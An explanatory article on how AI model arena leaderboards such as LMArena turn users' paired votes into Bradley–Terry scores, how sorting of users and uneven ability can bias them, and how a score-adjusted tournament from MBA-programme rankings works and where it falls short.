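# Adjusting AI model leaderboards for user ability and sorting bias

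## How arena leaderboards rank models and what their users choose

An arena leaderboard ranks AI language models by users' votes on their answers. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model then turns many of these votes into one score per AI model. The best-known arena leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena, and it became a company in 2025. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that people had cast more than 4.2 million votes there by October 2025. AI companies cite their rank when they launch a product.

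These voters choose when to visit, what to ask, and whether to vote, rather than being recruited as a panel. A model's score may therefore depend partly on who judged it, and readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

### One battle

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt. The user types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, list four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The user can also send a follow-up question to the same two models or close the page without voting. The site reveals the models' names only after a vote and picks new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. In the English-language battles from 2024 and 2025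 that Caoui analysed, users picked one of the two answers 68% of the time, called a tie 17% of the time and rejected both answers 15% of the time.

Arena hides model names to stop people voting for a brand. According to its *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the ranking if they are cast after the names appear or in Side by Side mode, where users pick both models. In Direct mode, users chat with one model they choose and cannot vote.

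That last separation became less strict in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since March the site has turned 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and that the resulting votes have counted since 12 May. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat. Both contestants continue a conversation that the user began with a model of their choice. Arena found that a contestant from the same company as that earlier model had an advantage, as did the answer shown on the left. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. Without the first correction, a company could gain points because many people already chat with its models.

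### From votes to points

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each AI model gets a number $\theta$, its Bradley–Terry score, and the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one model beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The leaderboard shows these scores on a more readable scale. Arena points are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, plus a constant that has no effect on the comparisons. With $R$ for points, the formula becomes

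$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

so a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 100 points means odds of $10^{0.25}$, or about 1.78 to one, and the higher model should win about 64% of the votes.

The scores come from a logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed votes most likely. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe each battle as a row of data with $+1$ for the left-hand model, $-1$ for the right-hand model and zero for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small arena with the same method and counted a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Counting ties this way pulls scores together. If a model wins 64% of the decisive votes against a rival but a fifth of all votes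 are ties, its share falls to about 61% and its lead falls from 100 points to 79.

The method also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C in 76% of votes. A site can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting thousands of votes on every pair, but only under the strong assumption that a single score per model is enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that Arena's method assumes this without testing it. Two possible reasons for the assumption to fail are differences between voters and the similarity of the two answers within a single vote, but Arena's data cannot separate them.

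### How Arena picks pairs and adjusts scores

Models are drawn at random, but not all have the same chance of selection. Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. A public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The version dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave the example of drawing new and leading models more often. The current text omits this example, so it is unclear whether the practice has stopped.

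To correct for uneven draws, Arena has weighted votes since July 2025 in inverse proportion to how often each pair of models appears. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives the weight of each vote as one divided by its pair's share of all votes. A vote in a pairing with 10,000 battles therefore counts a tenth as much as a vote in a pairing with 1,000. Arena states that this weighting keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the chances of drawing each pair.

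If every model had one score that held for all voters and all prompts, how often two models were paired would affect only the precision of the scores, and nobody would need weights to avoid bias. Weights start to matter when voters disagree and the single score is a compromise between them. They then keep the most frequent pairings from dominating the compromise, but they cannot change who voted in each pairing.

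*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes pair selection on other grounds. It documents private testing with selective reporting of scores, unequal access to data between companies, and the retirement of models without announcement. These criticisms concern the conduct of the platform and the AI companies, and would apply even if every voter were identical.

The other big default is style control. People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Li and colleagues added four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. For each feature they take the difference between the two answers and divide it by the sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens thus differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the raw gap is 20 tokens both times. The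 fit then has an extra term,

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma^{\top} z,$$

where $z$ holds the style differences, rescaled to a common unit, and $\gamma$ holds their estimated effects. Length dominated. In the values that Arena published in 2024, which Huang and colleagues reproduce, its coefficient was 0.249 and none of the others exceeded 0.031. Between two equally good models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale would win about 56% of the votes.

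In 2024, controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the day and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. Style control has been the default view since May 2025, but in August of that year Arena returned its ranking of search models to the plain Bradley–Terry fit because style seemed to work differently there. The effects of style may also vary between groups of voters. Huang and colleagues, whose voters were visitors to an AI conference and people online, estimated a coefficient of 0.294 for lists, almost ten times Arena's. However, the uncertainty was wide (0.118 to 0.485), and the models were also different.

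It is hard to tell whether style control makes a ranking more accurate. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and worry that a model that explains its reasoning step by step will write both longer and better answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French government's arena, compar:IA, likewise notes that adjusting for style can change a ranking without settling whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. All four style features describe the answer, and although Arena removes some suspicious voters, none of its default adjustments accounts for a voter's skill.

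### The four choices behind a vote

A vote enters the regression only after someone comes to the site, asks something, gets responses from certain models, and decides to vote. Who makes each of these choices depends on the kind of ranking.

| Choice | Anonymous battles | Sites where users pick a model | Rankings by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes | User | User | User, or the user's employer |
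| What they ask | User | User | User |
| Which models they meet | Platform, by random draw | User picks one; the platform may draw its rival | User |
| Whether they vote | User | User | No vote; each use counts as a choice |

The people who use these sites are not a representative sample of any population. Caoui describes Arena's users as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, who may notice small quality differences that other people would miss. compar:IA attracts different users. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that the site is widely used in schools and universities, and they expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. They also warn that the prompts, the user population and self-selection all influence the leaderboard, and they advise treating its rankings as indicative.

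Users of different platforms ask about different things. Coding and mathematics made up about 17% of English battles in Caoui's data from spring and summer 2025, while their share of ChatGPT conversations had fallen to 5.1%. On compar:IA, science, technology and education account for almost a third of prompts. The site suggests prompts, but users choose them in fewer than 6% of queries, so the mix of topics is largely the users' own choice.

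In 2025, LMArena told its users that there was "no pressure to vote" if they were unsure which answer was better, so the votes over-represent people who felt sure. By February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and about 250,000 votes. The gap overstates how many people abstain, since one conversation can contain several prompts, but it is consistent with many people not voting. Arena also discards votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, and its removal of repeated prompts filters out around 10% of all votes.

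The three kinds of ranking differ mainly in how the models are chosen. In an anonymous battle, the user has no influence over the choice set (the options a person chooses between), which here is the two models on the screen. Caoui considers this one of the data's main attractions for an economist, because users don't select into using a particular model. On some other sites, such as Scale AI's Showdown, users are already chatting with a model of their choice, called the in-flow model, when the platform offers them a battle.

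Usage rankings count how much traffic each model receives, for example on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. Customers choose among the models they have heard of, can afford and have permission to use, and nobody records which models those are. Two studies that Caoui cites show that usage can differ greatly from quality. In one, closed models dominated traffic on OpenRouter even where open alternatives were cheaper and better. In the other, most firms sent the vast majority of their requests to a single model, which suggests that many of them were not comparing models at all.

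### Sorting bias, and what it is not

Sorting means that different kinds of users end up with different models, prompts or opponents. Sorting bias is the ranking error caused by mistaking the effects of sorting for differences in model quality.

Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, write equally good code. Professional programmers mostly choose Alder, and beginners mostly choose Birch. The site sometimes sets the chosen model against a third, Cedar, whose code looks polished but often contains mistakes. The programmers spot the mistakes and vote for Alder 80% of the time. The beginners miss them and split their votes evenly between Birch and Cedar. These votes put Alder 241 points above Cedar and Birch level with Cedar, so the leaderboard ranks Alder 241 points above Birch, even though the same users would have judged the two equal.

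Random pairing breaks this chain, because programmers and beginners would then meet Alder equally often. But it does so only within a given period, because both the visitors and each model's chance of being drawn change over time, and a model released in October never meets the people who voted in March. Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might fear, because voters' comparisons can stay stable while their standards rise. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also grew harsher. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

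Disagreement among users is a separate problem, which random pairing does not solve. Suppose that programmers prefer Alder to Birch by 70 to 30, that beginners prefer Birch by the same margin, and that models are assigned to everyone at random. If the two groups cast equally many votes, the models tie. If programmers cast three quarters of the votes, Alder wins 60% of them and leads by 70 rating points. Each result is correct for the mix of voters that produced it. Which one the leaderboard should report depends on its target population, meaning the mix of users and prompts for which the ranking is meant to hold.

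This kind of disagreement does exist. Caoui estimates that models with high scores on coding benchmarks please users more on mathematics and coding prompts and less on writing and casual conversation. A difference between how programmers and beginners rank models therefore does not by itself establish sorting bias. An analyst must also show that the two groups encountered different models, prompts or opponents.

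In the example, the bias arose because programmers and beginners judged different models. An analyst might try to remove it by comparing models only within ability groups, sets of users with similar measured ability, and then combining the results. A more unusual option is the score-adjusted tournament, which Federico Echenique and Michael Olabisi devised in 2025 to rank MBA programmes from applicants' choices and test scores. Either approach needs a measure of ability, which can mean skill at the task itself or skill at judging answers to it, and a user may have one without the other. Arena's public data include no measure of either. For the release of about 136,000 votes from 2025, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to group voters by the language of their prompts, because the data contained nothing else to identify groups by.

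Even a good measure of users' ability might miss the cause. If programmers used Alder because their employers paid for it, and voted for it out of habit, knowing their test scores would not help much.

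## What the score-adjusted tournament computes

Economists ranked universities by people's choices long before websites ranked language models that way. Both kinds of ranking have the problem that people choose from different sets of options. Echenique and Olabisi designed the score-adjusted tournament in response to an earlier ranking of American colleges that solved only part of this problem.

### Ranking colleges by where students enrol

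A student with offers from several colleges can enrol at only one. Avery, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *A Revealed Preference Ranking of U.S. Colleges and Universities*, treat that decision as a small tournament, in which the chosen college beats all the others that made an offer. Each college $j$ gets a score $\theta_j$, and a student with offers from the colleges in a set $S$ enrols at $j$ with probability

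$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{\theta_k}}$$

With two offers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena applies to pairs of models. The sum extends it to longer choice sets.

The data came from a survey of 3,240 strong students at 396 American high schools. Their average score on the SAT, the main college admission test, was 1357, around the 90th percentile. Harvard came first with $\theta = 9.13$, followed by Caltech (8.77) and Yale (8.52). Princeton was sixth with 8.02. These values imply that a student with offers from Harvard, Yale and Princeton would pick them with probabilities of about 53%, 29% and 18%. The model also included tuition, grants, distance from home and family ties to a college. Leaving these out hardly changed the order, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the full version.

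Avery and colleagues wanted to replace two statistics used in college guides, the admission rate and the share of admitted students who enrol (the yield). A college can improve both by rejecting strong applicants who will probably go elsewhere. Yield is also a poor measure of desirability. Harvard ranked only 139th by yield, because almost everyone who applies to an unselective local college enrols there. To test whether colleges could manipulate the new ranking in the same way, Avery and colleagues simulated a college that rejected every student with an offer from a significantly higher-ranked rival. The college rejected 19% of its admitted students on average, and the median college gained nothing. In this model, losing a student to Harvard lowers a lower-ranked college's rating very little and winning one raises it a lot, so the college has no reason to avoid competing for those students.

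Colleges therefore can't do much damage by manipulating students' choice sets. But students shape their choice sets too, when they decide where to apply.

### Students choose their own choice sets

Echenique and Olabisi object that the set of colleges that admit a student results from the student's choices. Their example is that engineering schools and liberal arts colleges appeal to different people.

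Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. Of 1,000 students, 100 want to be engineers. All 1,000 apply to a liberal arts college, Arts, and only the 100 apply to an engineering school, Tech. Both admit everyone who applies. If 80 of the would-be engineers enrol at Tech, Tech beats Arts by four to one, even though 920 of the 1,000 students prefer Arts. The 900 who don't want to be engineers don't affect this comparison because they didn't apply to Tech.

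Avery and colleagues anticipated some of this. They prove that their scores converge on the true values even if students apply according to their chances of admission, as long as students at every level of aptitude have some chance of applying to any given pair of colleges. But they assume that students decide where to apply based on what they know of their own aptitude, and that aptitude is unrelated to personal taste. The would-be engineers choose based on taste, so the proof does not cover them.

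In the 2004 working-paper version, the same economists call Caltech's result "somewhat problematic" because people who are lukewarm about science don't apply there, and MIT is the only other leading school that admits many of the same students. They expected such self-selection to inflate the rankings of engineering schools, religious colleges and single-sex colleges. The published article supports this for Caltech, which came second overall but, like MIT, did not make the top 25 among students who planned to study humanities.

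Avery and colleagues also tested for self-selection. Before any college had replied, the students had listed colleges in order of preference, and the article builds one ranking from the first choices and another from the full lists. The two had correlations of 0.82 and 0.83 with the main ranking, and the same eight colleges stayed on top. Some colleges whose rank self-selection may have inflated did fall. Caltech dropped from second to seventh and sixth; Wellesley, a women's college, from 11th to 33rd and 29th; and Brigham Young, a Mormon university, from 21st to 47th and 53rd. But Smith, another women's college, barely moved in one ranking and rose 16 places in the other. The test is also limited because it used the colleges where students planned to apply, so the 900 students who ignored Tech would be missing from it as well.

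Morrill and Troyan (2022), in *Desirable Rankings*, distrust enrolment choices for a different reason. A professor who leaves university A for university B may just be moving back home, which reveals little about either university. They propose learning from rejections instead. If a student preferred college A to the one they attended, but A rejected them, then A should normally rank higher. Unusual personal tastes distort this ranking less, because a college rises only by rejecting people who want to attend. But the analyst needs to know which colleges each student would have preferred to the one they attended.

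Echenique and Olabisi had test scores and a record of where people sent them, but no data on offers or rejections. Their model uses the scores to infer how applicants expected schools to respond.

### A model of who applies where

In the model, school $c$ has an admission threshold $t_c$, and an applicant with test score $s$ gets in with probability $F(s - t_c)$, where $F$ rises with the score and is the same for every school. Each applicant also assigns each school a value $v(c)$, which can differ between applicants. The method tries to recover a ranking of schools by selectivity, in which school A ranks above school B if A has the higher threshold and is therefore harder for everyone to get into. Applicants' values matter because nobody would apply to a harder school without valuing it more than an easier one.

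An applicant can apply to a limited number of schools and will attend the best one that makes an offer. Write $p(c)$ for the chance of admission and $V(k)$ for the expected value of the best list of $k$ schools. Then $V(1)$ is the largest available value of $p(c)v(c)$, and each longer list builds on a shorter one:

$$V(k) = \max_c \left\{\, p(c)\,v(c) + (1 - p(c))\,V(k-1) \,\right\}$$

The new application yields $v(c)$ if it succeeds. If it fails, the applicant still has the shorter list to fall back on. A better fallback makes it worth applying to a harder school, which is also why people with high scores do so.

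Suppose two applicants agree that one school, Hard, is worth 100 and another, Easy, is worth 60. Each may apply to two schools.

| | Chance at Hard | Chance at Easy | First choice of application | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorer | 40% | 85% | Easy (51, against 40 for Hard) | Hard (total 70.6, against 58.7 for another school like Easy) |
| Higher scorer | 80% | 95% | Hard (80, against 57 for Easy) | Another school like Hard (total 96, against 91.4 with Easy) |

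The lower scorer applies to Easy and Hard, and the higher scorer applies to two schools like Hard. If we order each list from least to most valued, the higher scorer's school is at least as good as the lower scorer's in both positions. Lemma 3 of Echenique and Olabisi's article proves that this holds for any two people with the same tastes.

Theorem 1 extends the result to a whole population. Under the model's assumptions, the average number of applications that people with score $s$ send to school $c$ and all more selective schools never falls as $s$ rises. The share of people who apply to the most selective school therefore never falls as the score rises. For a school in the middle, the share may rise at first and then drop, as the people with the highest scores apply to more selective schools instead.

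The proof needs several assumptions. One is that $F$ is concave, so that each extra point on the test raises the chance of admission by less than the one before. This looks wrong for long shots, where a curve of admission chances is usually S-shaped and still getting steeper. Fortunately, the result survives a weaker condition. An applicant with a fallback worth $V$ prefers the harder school $H$ to the easier school $E$ for the next application if

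$$p(H)\,(v(H) - V) \ge p(E)\,(v(E) - V),$$

so what matters is the ratio of the two chances. That ratio moves in favour of the harder school as the score rises whenever the logarithm of $F$ is concave, and this is true of the usual S-shaped curves, the normal and the logistic.

Another assumption is that people with higher scores may apply to at least as many schools as people with lower scores. If strong candidates were confident enough to send only one application, the number of applications to good schools could fall as scores rise. The example also depends on a second school just like Hard. Without one, both applicants would send the same two applications, and an analyst could learn nothing by comparing them. Echenique and Olabisi therefore assume that every school has duplicates, and they argue that this assumption makes little practical difference when there are many schools to choose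 from.

Echenique and Olabisi's proof allows any mixture of tastes in the population, but it implicitly assumes that the mixture is the same at every score. This is the assumption most likely to fail. If high scorers happened to prefer big cities, for reasons unrelated to their chances of admission, schools in big cities would rise in the ranking. Their own results show that tastes can differ considerably between groups. They ranked programmes separately for US citizens and for non-citizens who took the test in the United States, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.71. Brigham Young was 27th for citizens and 555th for non-citizens. If the proportion of non-citizens changes with the score, some of this difference in taste will appear in the combined ranking as a difference in selectivity.

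The model also treats each school's decision as an independent draw, as in a well-known 2006 framework by Chade and Smith. According to *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024), critics complain that this framework fails to predict that people commonly apply to "safety schools", which are almost certain to admit them. Ali and Shorrer (2025), in *Hedging When Applying*, account for safety schools by allowing decisions to be correlated. Someone rejected by one school is then more likely to be rejected by more selective ones too, which makes it worthwhile to apply to both very safe and very ambitious options. High scorers who hedge in this way could break the ordering in Lemma 3 at the bottom of their lists. People also don't always pick the best list. Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, found that under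 correlated admissions people applied much more aggressively and left out attractive safe options. If low scorers overreach, their applications will look more like those of high scorers, and the scores will carry less information.

### From pairs of applicants to a tournament

The tournament uses Lemma 3 as a scoring rule. It compares two people with the same tastes. If the higher scorer applies to A but not B, and the lower scorer applies to B but not A, the tournament counts this in favour of A.

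A single comparison of this kind can be wrong, so it is worth working out how often. Let each person apply to five schools, and label them from least to most selective: $c^1, \dots, c^5$ for the lower scorer and $d^1, \dots, d^5$ for the higher scorer. There are 25 ways to pair a school from one list with a school from the other. Lemma 3 gives $c^k \le d^k$ for each position $k$. Whenever $i \le j$, it follows that

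$$c^i \le c^j \le d^j,$$

which fixes the order of 15 pairs. In the other ten, the lower scorer's school comes from a higher position than the higher scorer's, and either one may be more selective. At worst, then, 15 comparisons are right and ten are wrong.

Echenique and Olabisi describe the guarantee for five applications as "33% more correct than incorrect comparisons", but 15 correct comparisons are 50% more than 10 incorrect ones. They probably mean that there are at least a third fewer incorrect comparisons than correct ones, since the difference of five is a third of 15.

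People often apply to some of the same schools, and the tournament leaves out anyone who applied to both schools in a match-up. This improves the guarantee. If two of the five schools are on both lists, three remain on each side, and at least six of the nine pairs are correct.

However, the guarantee holds only for all the pairs taken together, so any particular pair may still be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the lower scorer applies to Low and Reach, the higher scorer applies to Safe and Top, and the true order from easiest to hardest is Low, Safe, Reach, Top. Three of the four comparisons are correct, but the fourth puts Safe above Reach because the higher scorer used Safe as insurance while the lower scorer took a chance on Reach. With enough applicants like these two, the tournament would rank Safe above Reach. Applicants with middling scores may correct the error, but the lemma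 doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Three versions of the rule

The article contains three descriptions of how to keep score, and they amount to different rules. In the formal definition, each school collects a set of people:

$$R(A,B) = \{\, i : i \text{ applies to } A, \text{ and some } j \text{ with } s_j < s_i \text{ applies to } B \,\}$$

School A beats school B if $R(A,B)$ has more members than $R(B,A)$. An applicant to A therefore counts once if they outscore at least one applicant to B.

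Echenique and Olabisi match every application with every other one from the same test year and count how often the higher scorer picked each school. Each pair counts separately, so an applicant to A who outscores five applicants to B contributes five points to A.

The note under the paper's results table defines a third version, in which a school gets a point for each person who chose it and not its rival, if at least one person with a higher score chose the rival.

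They differ in a small example. Three people apply only to A, with scores of 700, 650 and 550. Five apply only to B, with scores of 680, 600, 590, 580 and 570.

| Rule | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definition: applicants who outscore someone at the rival | 2 | 5 | B |
| Pair counting: pairs in which the school's own applicant scores higher | 9 | 6 | A |
| Table note: applicants whom someone at the rival outscores | 2 | 5 | B |

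Pair counting gives A a total of nine, because the applicant with 700 outscores all five applicants to B, the one with 650 outscores four, and the one with 550 outscores none. It gives B a total of six, because the applicant with 680 outscores two of A's applicants and the other four outscore one each. The formal definition counts each applicant who outscores at least one of the other's applicants. That gives A two, the applicants with 700 and 650, and gives B all five, since each outscores A's applicant with 550. The table note gives the same totals, but it counts applicants who are outscored by at least one of the other's applicants. A's applicants with 650 and 550 count because B's applicant with 680 outscores them, and all five of B's count because A's applicant with 700 outscores them.

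The third rule can't be what the authors intended, because a school would rise in the ranking by attracting weaker candidates. If A's applicants scored 700 and 690 and B's scored 500, 490 and 480, B would win three to nil.

The formal definition has roughly the right idea but is nearly useless with a lot of data. Among thousands of applicants, most schools will attract someone with a very low score. Almost every applicant to A or B then outscores somebody at the other school, so each school's total comes close to its number of applicants, and the tournament ends up ranking schools by how many people apply.

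The published ranking suggests that Echenique and Olabisi counted pairs. It places Cornell's one-year accelerated MBA 16th, just ahead of New York University's main programme. The Cornell course presumably draws far fewer applicants than NYU's large full-time programme in Manhattan, so a ranking by popularity would be unlikely to put it ahead. From here on, "score-adjusted tournament" means the pair-counting version.

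### Pair counting is a Mann–Whitney comparison

Pair counting is equivalent to a standard statistic. The Mann–Whitney statistic compares two groups by taking every possible pair with one member from each and counting how often the first group's member has the higher value. For the $n_A$ people who chose only A and the $n_B$ people who chose only B, it is

$$U_A = \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

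If no scores are tied, $U_A + U_B = n_A n_B$, so A wins when $U_A / (n_A n_B)$ is above one half. This ratio is the probability that a randomly chosen A-only applicant outscores a randomly chosen B-only applicant. In the small case it is 9/15, or 60%.

Within a test year, popularity cancels out of this fraction. If ten people with the same score replace each of B's five applicants, pair counting gives A the win by 90 to 60, which is still 60%. The formal definition gives B the win by 50 to 2. Across several test years, popularity has some influence on how much weight each year gets.

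The tournament is therefore close to a simpler ranking by applicants' average scores. In the small case, A also has the higher mean, 633 against 604. Unlike that ranking, the tournament leaves out people who applied to both schools, and it uses only the order of the scores, so one brilliant applicant to an obscure school can't distort the result much. Echenique and Olabisi give this limit on distortion as a reason for not just taking averages.

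They also used two other measures, which come more directly from Theorem 1. Let $g_s(c)$ be the share of people with score $s$ who apply to school $c$. The first measure adds up how this share changes between every pair of scores, and gives more weight to scores that are further apart:

$$m(c) = \sum_{s,s'} \left(g_{s'}(c) - g_s(c)\right)(s' - s)$$

The second, $m^+$, counts only the pairs of scores in which the share moves in the same direction as the score. The test had 61 possible scores, so the maximum is $61 \times 60 = 3{,}660$. Harvard's value was 3,612.

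A school's popularity affects its $m$, which doubles if twice as many people apply at every score. This may explain some of the differences between the rankings. New York University falls from ninth by $m$ to 17th in the tournament, and the University of California, Los Angeles falls from 12th to 19th, while Dartmouth rises from 11th to seventh. The measure can also give odd results for schools with few applicants, because it gives an extreme score with hardly any candidates as much weight as a common one. The University of Minnesota's Duluth campus ranks 27th by $m$, just above Indiana University's main campus, even though Duluth's share rises with the score in only 38% of comparisons. Duluth is not in the tournament's top 35.

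### Results for MBA programmes

Echenique and Olabisi applied these measures to the GMAT, the standard admission test for business schools. The organisation that runs the test gave them anonymous records of tests in the United States from July 2006 to June 2015. The records cover about 490,000 candidates, who sent more than 1.7 million score reports, roughly three and a half each, to 688 full-time MBA programmes. Candidates could send up to five for free and paid $28 for each extra one. Sending a score is not quite the same as applying, but the test's owner says the two are very closely related, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98.

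Harvard won all 687 of its match-ups. MIT came second with 686 wins, followed by the University of Pennsylvania, Stanford and Chicago. To check this order, Echenique and Olabisi compared it with the 2018 *US News & World Report* ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with US News, top 50 |
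|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.88 |
| $m$ | 0.92 |
| $m^+$ | 0.94 |

Agreement is weaker further down the ranking. The reported correlation with US News is 0.72 over the top 100 schools. The correlation between the paper's own measures, $m$ and $m^+$, also weakens, from above 0.9 within the top 50 to 0.68 across all programmes. It would be unwise to rely on either measure to choose between the 200th and the 300th programme.

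Two further checks used $m$. About 22% of the candidates took the test more than once, and counting only the schools they chose at their best attempt gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.98). Rankings from tests before and after July 2011 had a correlation of 0.86, so the order is fairly stable over time, as one would expect of reputations.

### What agreement with US News proves

The 0.88 correlation with the US News expert ranking suggests that the tournament works, but the evidence would be stronger if applicants didn't read that ranking. Morrill and Troyan cite two earlier studies which found that the US News college rankings influence where people apply. If MBA applicants behave the same way, strong candidates aim for the schools US News ranks highest, and the tournament recovers the US News ranking from their applications, even if that ranking is wrong.

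The rankings may also agree because they measure similar things. For colleges, Morrill and Troyan list the acceptance rate and the yield among the US News inputs. The acceptance rate directly measures selectivity, and the tournament is also meant to rank colleges by selectivity. Much simpler methods, such as counting applicants or averaging their scores, might agree with US News about as well. Echenique and Olabisi give reasons for preferring the tournament to both, but they do not report how closely either would have matched US News.

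How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Echenique and Olabisi write mostly about reputation and perceived value, and where applicants got their opinions doesn't matter if the ranking is meant to measure reputation. The tournament also has a practical advantage over US News because schools can't improve their position by submitting flattering data. The agreement is much weaker evidence of educational quality, however. Che, Hahm and colleagues (2019) argue that applicants give up programmes that would suit them better to get into more prestigious ones, and they support this with students' choice of majors at Seoul National University. Such applicants raise a prestigious programme's rank in the tournament even when it is worse for them.

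A school that rose in the US News rankings because of false data would be a more informative test. If high-scoring applicants followed the published rank, the tournament would also rank the school too high, but if they ignored it, their choices would reflect some knowledge of their own.

### The tournament does not hold ability fixed

The score-adjusted tournament uses applicants' test scores to detect sorting, which is its only evidence about the schools. It does not remove the effect of those scores to compare schools on equal terms, even though the phrase "score-adjusted" suggests that it does.

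Suppose that 100 people with high scores and 100 with low scores each apply to one of two schools, and that in each group 80 choose A and 20 choose B. The tournament gives a tie, even though A is four times as popular as B in both groups. The higher scorer chose A and the lower scorer chose B in $80 \times 20 = 1{,}600$ pairs, and the reverse happened in $20 \times 80 = 1{,}600$ pairs. Pairs with equal scores don't count.

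Now let the choices differ between the groups.

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 higher scorers | 40 | 60 |
| 100 lower scorers | 10 | 90 |

B has a majority in both groups, so a comparison within ability groups would give B the win. The tournament gives A the win by six to one, because the higher scorer chose A in $40 \times 90 = 3{,}600$ pairs and B in only $60 \times 10 = 600$.

For business schools, the tournament's answer can be right, because many people who chose B may have wanted A but expected it to reject them. That fear weakens as scores rise, so if a school gains applicants at higher scores, people with lower scores were probably avoiding it only because it was hard to get into. This argument depends entirely on the risk of rejection. Someone picking a language model from a menu faces no such risk, so B's majority in both groups would be good evidence that people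 prefer B.

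## Measuring user ability, and what expert rankings show

Analysts can't use test scores to uncover hidden demand for language models, but they could still use a measure of ability for the simpler task of comparing models among voters of similar skill. However, arenas have no measure as good as the GMAT.

### What made the GMAT score usable

An outside body set and marked the GMAT, and it had no stake in which business school ranked first. The test placed every candidate on one scale, so any two applicants could be compared. Echenique and Olabisi wanted to study which schools applicants chose, and that choice did not affect the score. Applicants already knew their score, or could guess it from practice tests, when they decided where to send it.

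Each possible substitute on an arena lacks at least one of these properties. The substitutes also differ in whether they measure skill at a task or at judging answers.

| Measure | Who sets it | Scale | Can the votes affect it? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAT score | Testing organisation | One numerical scale | No | Skill at the test |
| Profession | User's résumé, read by an AI model | Categories with no order | No | Probable skill at some tasks |
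| Education | User's résumé | A few rough levels | No | Schooling |
| Expert-level prompt | An AI model that reads the prompt | Yes or no | No | Difficulty of the task, and perhaps the user's knowledge |
| Agreement with other voters | The other voters | One numerical scale | Yes | Closeness to the majority |
| Voting history | The user's own votes | Depends on the statistic | Yes, unless the analyst uses only earlier votes | Care and consistency |

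The score-adjusted tournament requires knowing who scored higher in each pair of people. Profession can't provide this, since a lawyer doesn't rank above or below a nurse. Ability groups require only that people in the same group have similar skill.

### Grading voters by their votes

Every arena has a record of votes, so an obvious approach is to trust people more if they usually agree with everyone else. Crowd-BT, a well-known method from 2013, does this by extending the Bradley–Terry model. Each voter $k$ gets a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1, and votes for A over B with probability

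$$P_k(A \text{ beats } B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A voter with a reliability of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A reliability of 0.5 means voting at random, and 0 means voting as if the models' scores were reversed. The method estimates the reliabilities and the scores together, so people who seem to click at random have little influence on the ranking.

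This works well if voters' mistakes are unrelated, but not if many voters make the same mistake. Alder, for example, writes good code, while Cedar's code looks polished but often contains errors. Suppose that programmers vote for Alder 80% of the time, that beginners are swayed by the polish and vote for Cedar 70% of the time, and that there are three beginners for every programmer. Cedar then wins 57.5% of the votes and leads by 53 points.

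Crowd-BT would make this worse. With enough votes from each person, it would rate the beginners as reliable, because they are the majority, and the programmers as worse than random. Cedar's lead would grow to at least 241 points, because no value of $\eta_k$ can make a voter's predicted split more lopsided than the one the scores imply. The method can therefore fit the programmers' 80–20 split against Cedar only if the scores imply at least an 80–20 split in Cedar's favour.

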